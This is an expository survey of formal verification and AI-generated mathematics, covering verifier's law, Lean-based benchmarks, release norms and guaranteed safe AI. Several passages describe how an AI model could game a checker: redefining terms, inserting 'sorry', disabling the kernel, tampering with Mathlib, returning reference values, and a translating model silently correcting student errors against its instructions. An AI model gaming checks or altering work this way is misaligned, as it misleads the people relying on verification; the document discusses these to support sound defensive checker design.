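Amit and colleagues also used a fixed verifier in their 2025 work on Self-Proving Models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the verifier questions the model about each answer before accepting it, both in training and in use. The verifier must be sound against every possible prover, but researchers measure how often the model convinces it only as an average over typical inputs. A poorly trained model would therefore have more answers rejected but be no more likely to get a wrong one accepted. The method works only for problems where someone can write such a verifier in advance.

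## Arguments for and against a systematic trade-off

Prover–verifier training made a model's solutions easier to check but less accurate, at least on grade-school problems. If capability and checkability conflicted systematically, something similar would happen with most tasks and methods, and people would have to give up mechanical checks to get better work from AI systems. Some arguments about whether they conflict go back to a dispute over program verification that began in 1979.

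### Work that nobody can specify

A mechanical check needs an exact specification, and most valuable tasks have none, so requiring checkable output limits a system to the tasks that do. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, made this argument about software. They wrote that specifications of textbook algorithms are short and stay the same for decades, while those of real systems are often as long as the systems themselves and change daily or hourly. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill. They also mention an estimate that user interfaces and error messages made up more than half the code in production systems. Lipton (2022), in *discussion about proving again*, still held that the correctness of real systems is too complex and case-based for mathematical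 proof methods.

Once someone has written down 3,000 pay rates, a program can apply them as easily as three, and the railway had to write them down to pay anyone. But nobody can write down exactly when a user will understand an error message. The argument is sound for requirements that can't be written down exactly, and it explains why the share of mechanically checkable output falls as people give AI systems more varied work. It does not show that greater capability causes this fall, since a weaker model's literature review was no easier to check mechanically.

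A related argument is that a system that must produce formal proofs can use only the mathematics in formal libraries. Google DeepMind's team gave this as a reason for having Aletheia work in prose. The restriction was real in 2025, but it has weakened as models have learned to write the missing theory themselves, as one did with class field theory. This counts against a systematic trade-off, which would persist or grow as models improve. A system can also look for an argument in prose and formalise it afterwards, so the library need not limit the search. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering after decades as a fringe pursuit.

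### When people can no longer follow the work

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime," in which AI systems are so capable that at least one of four things is true: people can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models, can't confirm the reference answers, can't assess whole solutions, or can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

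A proof kernel seems to be the obvious remedy, because it needs no understanding of the subject. Marro and colleagues give three objections to relying on formal verification in general:

1. **Coverage.** Many important tasks resist formalisation. Even in mathematics, formalising a proof often takes more work than writing it in prose.
2. **Specification.** A solution may satisfy its specification although the specification is wrong.
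3. **Scalability.** If an AI system writes the formal proof, someone still has to verify it. People could have checked a short proof informally, and with a long one they must trust the system they are trying to evaluate.

The objection about specifications still holds, as does the first half of the objection about coverage. The second half is out of date because models now formalise research results within weeks or less. The objection about scalability was mistaken from the start, because people have to trust the kernel and the formal statement but not the system that wrote the proof, as with the Riemann proof.

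For work that nobody has formalised, Marro and colleagues propose accepting an answer if no rival model can point to a specific error in it. The rival must supply a witness, meaning evidence that can be checked by looking at a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample or a failing test. If a model claims that 8051 is prime, for example, the number 83 is a witness against the claim, because a single division shows that it is a factor. If no rival finds a factor, the claim is accepted, but it could still be false.

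In one experiment, eight models each wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and answered the other models' questions. The model that wrote a question could dispute an answer to it. The two models then debated and the other models voted. If the vote was not unanimous, people made the decision. Of 618 disputed answers, 44 reached a person. The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their results on contest problems, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

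The ranking also stayed almost the same when a model replaced the human adjudicators, even when that model was GPT-3.5, by far the weakest. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could adjudicate disputes between systems more capable than themselves. This evidence is weak, because people had decided so few cases that a different adjudicator could hardly have changed the ranking, and because people with a master's degree or doctorate could still understand the questions.

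GPT-5.4 later compared 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers, with both answers in each pair addressing the same question. In 160 pairs, or 4.2%, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Among the strongest models, contradictions occurred in at most 0.4% of pairs. This test cannot detect a mistake that both models made.

### Why rare correct answers are a problem for judges

Even a fairly accurate judge becomes unreliable when few of the answers it sees are correct. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a share p of all answers is correct, the share of passed answers that are correct is

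0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

For 1,000 answers, this works out as follows:

| Correct answers among the 1,000 | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. When only 50 answers are correct, it would have to pass at most five of the 950 wrong ones, about 0.5% instead of 10%, for 90% of the answers it passes to be correct again.

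If a checker passes no wrong answers, the second term in the denominator disappears and every passed answer is correct, however small p is. This holds even if the checker rejects half the correct answers. Apart from rare bugs, a proof kernel passes no invalid proofs, but most test suites pass some incorrect programs.

As models become more capable, a judge's approval can become stronger or weaker evidence that an answer is correct. On a fixed set of problems, a better model gives more correct answers, so p rises. But people then try the model on harder problems, where p may be very low. If developers also train the model against the judge, the judge may approve more of its wrong answers. This is a reason to want mechanical checks for the most ambitious work, but it does not imply that such checks become harder to obtain.

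### Verifier's law

The main argument against a trade-off is that AI improves fastest where checking is easy. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes as a "law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in this sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

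1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The reasoning is that a model learns most when it can make many attempts and get an informative score for each. One of Wei's examples, a problem of the kind AlphaEvolve works on, is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side length 1. A program can quickly check whether the small hexagons fit and compare the outer hexagon's size with earlier results.

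People can also make a task easier to check by preparing materials such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests. If the law holds, developers who want better models have a reason to do this work, and capability and checkability should often grow together.

Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few to compare these with. The prediction about solvable tasks is also hard to refute, because an easily checked task that stays unsolved might not be solvable.

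AlphaProof's training fits the law well. The 2025 olympiad results fit it less well, because general language models reached a gold-medal score by writing proofs in prose, which is much harder to check than Lean. Those models had far more prose than Lean to learn from, and the law doesn't account for the supply of training data. The law also concerns the reward in training, not what users receive. For example, developers trained models with answer keys, but no program could check the explanations those models wrote.

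Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei mentions that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing whether it benefits people would take years. A stronger model can propose more diets, but each trial takes just as long.

One of the essay's examples of easy checking is doubtful. Wei writes that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether a photo uploads, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or whether another developer could maintain the code. The law may therefore hold for the part of a task that people can check, while the rest improves more slowly.

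### More claims than experts can audit

Kallel and El Louadi take a third position: cheap proof checking shifts the work of verification to other people. An expert still has to audit each result, which here means comparing the formal statement with the question people wanted to answer. Let B be the budget for generating results, g the cost of one machine-checked result, H the hours that qualified experts have available, and a the hours one audit takes. Then

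results ≤ B/g and audits ≤ H/a

Suppose a field has 2,000 expert hours a year and an audit takes 40 hours, so experts can audit 50 results. If each result costs $2,000, AI systems can produce 500 results on a budget of $1 million, and experts can audit 10% of them. If the cost falls to $200, the same budget covers 5,000 results, and experts can audit only 1%. The certificates are as reliable as before, but a certificate is now very weak evidence that anyone has examined what the theorem means.

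Free proof checking will usually reduce the verification work for each result, although Kallel and El Louadi conclude that it does not. With a prose proof, an expert has to check the reasoning as well as the statement, which took First Proof's referees about a day and a half per solution. With a formal proof, the expert only has to check the statement. That may take longer than it used to, because the expert no longer learns about the objects by reading the proof, but usually not by enough to outweigh the time saved. The backlog in the model comes from the number of results.

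The model also assumes that each result needs its own audit. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had audited the formal statement years before the proof existed. Fukui describes how Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed a problem with an early Lean version. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean assigns it one that nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that it is about −0.98, and the current statement explicitly excludes s = 1.

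That audit serves every later attempt on the problem. If n proofs address the same statement, the audit work comes to a/n per proof. This helps most with famous problems, but as Fukui points out, most papers prove theorems that nobody has stated in advance. Kallel and El Louadi also acknowledge that H is fixed only over a few years, since more mathematicians are learning to read formal languages.

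### The dispute over program verification

The idea that proof checking leaves the hardest judgement to people comes from two earlier papers. In the first, De Millo and colleagues argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, restating and using it, and that nobody would do this with the long, tedious verification of a program. This process can miss a mistake for years, as it did with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which Percy Heawood found a flaw 11 years later. But De Millo and colleagues wrote that it is other mathematicians, not formal logic, who find such mistakes.

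They also thought that automatic verification would fail in practice. The answer for a real system would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because any system that large has faults. The verified compiler CompCert and the verified operating system kernel seL4 have since refuted this prediction.

Some critics replied at once. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) quotes W. D. Maurer's reply that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and people simply trust the compiler. Computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a "general election" should not decide whether a theorem is correct. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport praised some observations in the paper he had criticized, but complained that it contrasted a reasonable approach to engineering with the most naive view of verification.

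Asperti and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a proof, certifying that a theorem is true and explaining why. They suggest that computers could do the certifying and people the explaining. When the Riemann proof of 2026 appeared, it certified that the theorem was true but did not explain why.

De Millo and colleagues argued that people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so some step between them must be informal. This is one of their objections that is harder to dismiss. Maurer accepted it and replied that a proof of correctness has a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other.

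A second argument is that a match between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people derived the two independently. In practice, developers change each in response to failures of the other. The same concern arises when one AI system writes both a formal statement and its proof.

The other early paper, *Program verification* by the philosopher Fetzer (1988), argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about running programs, which are physical causes. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) replied that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

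Bevier, Smith and Young gave another reply, which Barwise (1989) summarises in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. They argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter here, and that denying any useful connection between the two would make physical science impossible.

Barwise's own answer falls between these positions. A proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and no proof can show that the model fits the machine. But people can have good evidence that it fits, as they do when they use mathematics to design other things, and that evidence justifies confidence, though not certainty.

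### Can a program check what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's argument to the meaning of formal statements. Suppose someone wants a program to check whether a formal statement expresses an informal question.

1. The program can only compare formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q. Call this Q′.
2. Someone must now make sure that Q′ expresses Q, which is the same problem again.
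3. A further formal version would raise the problem once more, so the chain can end only when someone judges that a formal object has the intended meaning.

Benchmarks for automatic translation into Lean do not avoid the regress, because people decided which formal statement matches each informal one.

The argument shows that statement fidelity is not mechanically checkable, meaning that no fixed program can decide it without judgement. Kallel and El Louadi also claim that nobody can automate this step, but that does not follow, because a language model can read Q in ordinary language and compare it with S. The model may be wrong, and as with any judge, its approval is weaker evidence if most of the statements it sees are faulty. How well models do this is an empirical question. Miranda (2026) argues more cautiously in *Asking the Right Question* that people should let the verifier check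 the answer but check the question themselves, because they "may not be able to outsource" deciding what they want.

Barwise's reply to Fetzer applies here too. People can gather evidence that a statement is right without proving it, for instance by testing it on cases where they know the answer.

Formal proof can also make the final judgement easier. After the release of the Riemann proof, Andrew Sutherland connected it to other statements that mathematicians had already shown to be equivalent to the hypothesis, Fukui reports. One of these is due to Jeffrey Lagarias. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

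σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

for every positive whole number n. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.8. Someone still has to judge that the Lean version of this inequality means what it should, but that person does not need to know what the zeta function is. Mathematics has many such equivalences. No theorem offers a simpler equivalent of the requirement that users understand an error message.

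## Rules and designs that ask for checkable outputs

Competition organisers can require entrants to produce checkable outputs, as the SAT Competition did when it required proofs from solvers that answered "unsatisfiable". Benchmark designers have since set similar requirements for AI systems that attempt open mathematical problems, and mathematicians have proposed similar requirements for companies that publish AI-generated results. Outside mathematics, the most ambitious proposal would require a proof that an AI system's actions are safe.

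### Solutions that a program can test

An open problem has no answer key. HorizonMath, a public benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, therefore uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe three kinds:

- **Closed forms.** Mathematicians can compute a quantity numerically but know no exact formula for it. A program evaluates the proposed formula and compares it with a reference value, normally to 20 digits.
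- **Better bounds.** The system must construct an object, such as a packing, that beats the best published one.
- **Existence.** Nobody has found an object with certain properties, and a program checks whether the proposed one has them all.

A construction that passes the check is a solution, but a formula that passes may still be wrong. For example, e^(π√163)/10¹⁸ and 0.262537412640768744 differ by less than 10⁻³⁰, so a comparison to 20 digits would wrongly show them as equal. Such coincidences are rare, and Wang and colleagues call the accepted formulas high-confidence conjectures.

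A system could also cheat by returning the reference value or a program that computes it. HorizonMath's prompts therefore show at most five significant figures of the value. HorizonMath also uses a model judge to screen each solution for forbidden operations, so the check is not fully mechanical.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, by Epoch AI, has 50 problems from working mathematicians and a separate checker for each. These checkers take a lot of work to write and can be faulty. Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were removed in July 2026 because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. The checkers are private, so outsiders cannot inspect them for faults.

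Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which neither benchmark can test. Also, no submission can pass if the object that a problem asks for does not exist. Epoch estimates that this is true of 10 to 40% of its problems, so even a perfect system might score only 60 to 90%. Anyone who runs a benchmark can adopt this design, and once the checkers exist, testing another system takes little work beyond running it.

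### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős accepts only Lean proofs. It has 68 conjectures, and a system solves one by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest. Any solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. At up to $300 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost about

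68 × $300 ÷ 2 = $10,200

each, including the failures. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of those three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. Erdős asked how small the largest number, N, can be in a set of n positive whole numbers with this property, and conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. It had already proved this in the main run, but at a cost of $405, which was over the limit.

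A score of this kind can understate a model's mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument that relies on standard theorems missing from Mathlib, and rebuilding them in Lean can take more work than the argument itself. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested frontier models on 341 formalisation tasks for which they already had the prose proof. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether the model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

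The Lean-only rule also gives no credit for partial results. If a model proved that one of the 68 conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, specialists might consider that the best result possible for now, but the model would score zero. A conjecture may even be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

The understatement is hard to measure because GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts ran out of money without an accepted proof, and the score does not show whether any of them had found a correct argument. Formalisation is becoming cheaper, though. Willison quotes OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026), a mathematician describes formalising a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours. Both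 were successful cases without the benchmark's $300 limit, so the understatement could still be large.

First Proof accepts prose and so avoids the cost of formalisation, but its referees have to repeat their work for every new system.

### What Comparator guarantees

To decide whether a submission counts, FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator, the tool from Lean's developers that checks a proof against a trusted statement file. It assumes that the author of the proof may be trying to cheat:

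| What a submission might do | How Comparator prevents it |
|---|---|
| Prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture | The two statements must be identical |
| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement must also be identical |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a gap with "sorry" | Only Lean's three standard axioms are allowed |
| Switch off the kernel while compiling | The kernel checks the whole proof again from scratch |
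| Run code during compilation to change the verdict | Compilation happens in a sandbox, and the verdict is computed outside it |

Epoch also runs the model and Comparator in separate isolated environments and passes only the Lean source between them. A model therefore can't pass the check by tampering with its own copy of Mathlib.

Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the statement itself.

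Any journal, benchmark or company that accepts Lean proofs could require a pass from Comparator. The cost is mostly computing time.

### Statements written before the proof

If a formal statement exists before any proof does, nobody can adjust it to suit the proof. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had this advantage. Formal Conjectures, an open-source library maintained by Google DeepMind, provides formal statements of other open problems. It supplied 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed each one.

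A statement written early can still be ambiguous. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on the 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, and it settled nine, which belonged to seven problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. Another, Erdős-741, concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, meaning the value that the share of numbers up to N in the set approaches as N grows. The share may not approach a single value, so mathematicians also define upper and lower densities. The agent disproved the statement for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density is still open.

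Some questions also need rewording. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each.

The Annals Challenge extends the idea to known results by stating theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean without proving them, as Alonso (2026) explains in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*. Such projects need expert reviewers, who are scarce. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. In Alonso's summary, they hold that a poor formalisation is worse than none.

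People who pose problems, offer prizes or run benchmarks could publish a Lean statement with each problem. They would mainly need a specialist's time to check each statement. Nobody can require such statements in advance for all of mathematics, because many theorems are not conjectured before someone proves them.

### Between prose and Lean

Some designs try to get part of Lean's reliability without requiring people to write Lean. Prover–verifier training teaches a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Two other projects let the author write as usual, then convert the finished text into a form that is easier to check.

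Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, divide a proof into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, all in ordinary language. The modules may rely on one another's conclusions, but not in a circle. Checking a prose proof then takes four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. It can then compare them with the original and repair any differences.
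2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
3. A model combines the reported errors into a verdict, at whatever level of strictness the user wants.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The error is harder to see when the two claims are pages apart than when they are next to each other.

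Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model that judged the original proof directly. On 200 AI-written competition proofs, both found around 90% of the errors, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers, which have longer proofs, it found significantly more of the 109 known errors. In all their tests, it found more errors than the direct judge at any given level of precision.

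Pseudo-formal proofs are still not mechanically checkable, because a model judges every module. Converting a proof into this form can also change the argument. Journals could use the method to screen submissions before sending them to referees, but this would take many model calls per paper, and passing would not guarantee that a proof is correct.

LeanSide, which Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built for an undergraduate linear algebra course, uses Lean's kernel. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, and a model translates each step into a Lean statement. Another model tries to prove that statement, and the student gets the result in prose, along with the system's interpretation of the step.

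In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, which experts also assessed. The system's errors were of several kinds:

| What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|
| A correct proof was marked as containing an error | 11 of 56 (20%) |
| A correct proof was marked as incomplete | 4 of 56 (7%) |
| A correct step was mistranslated | 18 of 1,038 (2%) |
| An incorrect step was mistranslated | 22 of 117 (19%) |
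| A correct, faithfully translated step was rejected | 40 of 1,020 (4%) |

LeanSide rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs, although it rarely accepted a bad one. Proofs averaged about 8.5 steps, so even a small error rate per step adds up. If each step independently had a 4% chance of rejection, about 29% of proofs of that length (1 − 0.96^8.5) would contain a rejected step. Many rejections occurred because the system used fast models with a small library of prepared lemmas, which did not cover unusual approaches.

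The mistranslations are more worrying. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that kept the Lean statement from compiling. The model fixed the error, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning, so Lean checked a step the student had not written. Students could often catch these changes by reading the system's interpretation, and they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations. A teacher could require students to use such a tool, but should not let it mark their work unsupervised.

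### Rules for releasing AI-generated results

Benchmark results include every failure, while companies can choose what to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao observed that AI successes in mathematics are announced and failures are not. A hundred solved problems would be stronger evidence of a system's ability if it had tried 120 than if it had tried 10,000.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They are unpaid, and AGMAI points out that they have no power over any company's decisions.

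The group received over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its recommendations on 29 September. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on the group's advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* allow a comparison:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
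| Lean proofs as far as possible, each with a statement file for Comparator | Lean code for many of the proofs, with more to follow |
| The prompts, time, cost and summarised reasoning for each result | Ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing use |
| How many comparable problems the models failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
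| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository, while it looks for a community-hosted one |
| Funding for people to understand the results, without directing them | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did not follow the group's first request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It argued that such tests help it develop tools for science. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of "total disregard" for the norms of research because it had ignored this request.

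Kallel and El Louadi propose two further disclosures: who checked that the formal statement was right, with their qualifications, and which definitions come from outside a vetted library. They suggest four levels of assurance:

1. The kernel has accepted the proof.
2. The statement is also in a separate file that people can audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also published an argument that it matches the original question.

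They place OpenAI's August results at the second level. Moving up a level would have taken an expert's time but no new technology.

The cost of these rules, and who could enforce them, varies:

| Rule | Who could impose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A short, separate statement file | Journals, repositories, benchmark organisers | Very little |
| A named reviewer for the statement | Journals and funders | Hours or days of a specialist's time |
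| A Lean proof | Journals, benchmark organisers, prize committees | Computing time and some delay |
| Failures reported with successes | Benchmark organisers; otherwise the company itself | Little work, but less impressive publicity |
| Prompts and methods | Journals; otherwise the company itself | Loss of commercial secrets |

Journals have less power over AI companies than the SAT Competition had over solver developers, because a company can publish on its own website. Peter Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) suggests that mathematicians demand a detailed account of how AI agents obtained each result, as experimental scientists do for their methods. One commenter replied that mathematicians had no leverage over the companies. Another argued that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most research. Woit answered that the purpose was to let mathematicians understand and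 use the new methods, which they can't do from a Lean file.

Some of the strongest objections concern the goals of mathematics rather than correctness. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), posted on 11 September, Tao joined 24 other Fields medallists in a declaration on AI companies' work in mathematics. Le Monde headlined the French version with the claim that the companies' goals diverge profoundly from those of mathematicians. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) states the underlying view that academic mathematics is about understanding and not only about answers. A rule requiring Lean proofs cannot ensure understanding, so AGMAI treats funding for human understanding as a separate obligation.

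The Leiden Declaration, another statement by mathematicians, calls for authors to disclose their use of AI. Scientific American reports that it also supports extra scrutiny of AI-generated proofs, because their errors can be subtle. First Proof's penalty for wrong proofs serves a similar purpose, because it discourages submitting work without checking it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues proposed a comparable standard for AI systems that act in the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on probability instead of a certainty.

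Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The specification is that the patient's blood sugar must not fall below 4 units on the usual European scale. The world model says that each dose of insulin lowers it by at most 3. If the current level is g, then d doses are safe when

g − 3d ≥ 4

At a level of 10, the system may give two doses. A program can check this rule before every action, however complicated the AI system is. But if exercise has made the patient more sensitive, so that each dose lowers the level by 4, two doses would bring it down to a dangerous 2. The proof would still be valid, but the world model it relies on would be wrong.

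Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that the most serious threats, such as engineered pathogens, involve biological and social systems that nobody can model precisely enough, and that a proof would also need current data about the world that nobody has. This applies Fetzer's argument about programs and computers to a much harder case. Barwise replied to Fetzer that people can have good evidence that a model fits. That reply works for a computer chip and perhaps for an insulin pump, but it is much weaker for a model of how millions of people will respond to what an AI system tells them.

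Dalrymple and colleagues described a range of options for each part, from informal to fully proved, and did not claim that every part had to be perfect. A cautious world model can allow for uncertainty. In the example, a designer could assume that each dose lowers blood sugar by up to 5. The system would then give only one dose when blood sugar is at 10, which is safer for sensitive patients but too little for many others.

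The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Since 2024, the most progress has been in producing proofs, which AI agents can now do even for a small operating system. World models and safety specifications have advanced much more slowly, and no one has proved that any general-purpose language model's effects on the world are safe. Even a proof that the software running a model computes the right function would not show that the model's answers are harmless.

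The approach is most practical where engineers already have good models and regulators already demand evidence, as with medical devices, aircraft and power grids. Regulators or buyers in these fields could require a certificate. For software and cryptography, Kallel and El Louadi recommend assigning named people to review specifications. For regulated decisions such as financial audits, where formal rules capture only part of what matters, they warn against reporting a mechanical pass as if it settled a question of meaning. Reviewing specifications would add cost, and operators would also lose some useful actions, because the system could not take safe actions that nobody had managed to prove safe.
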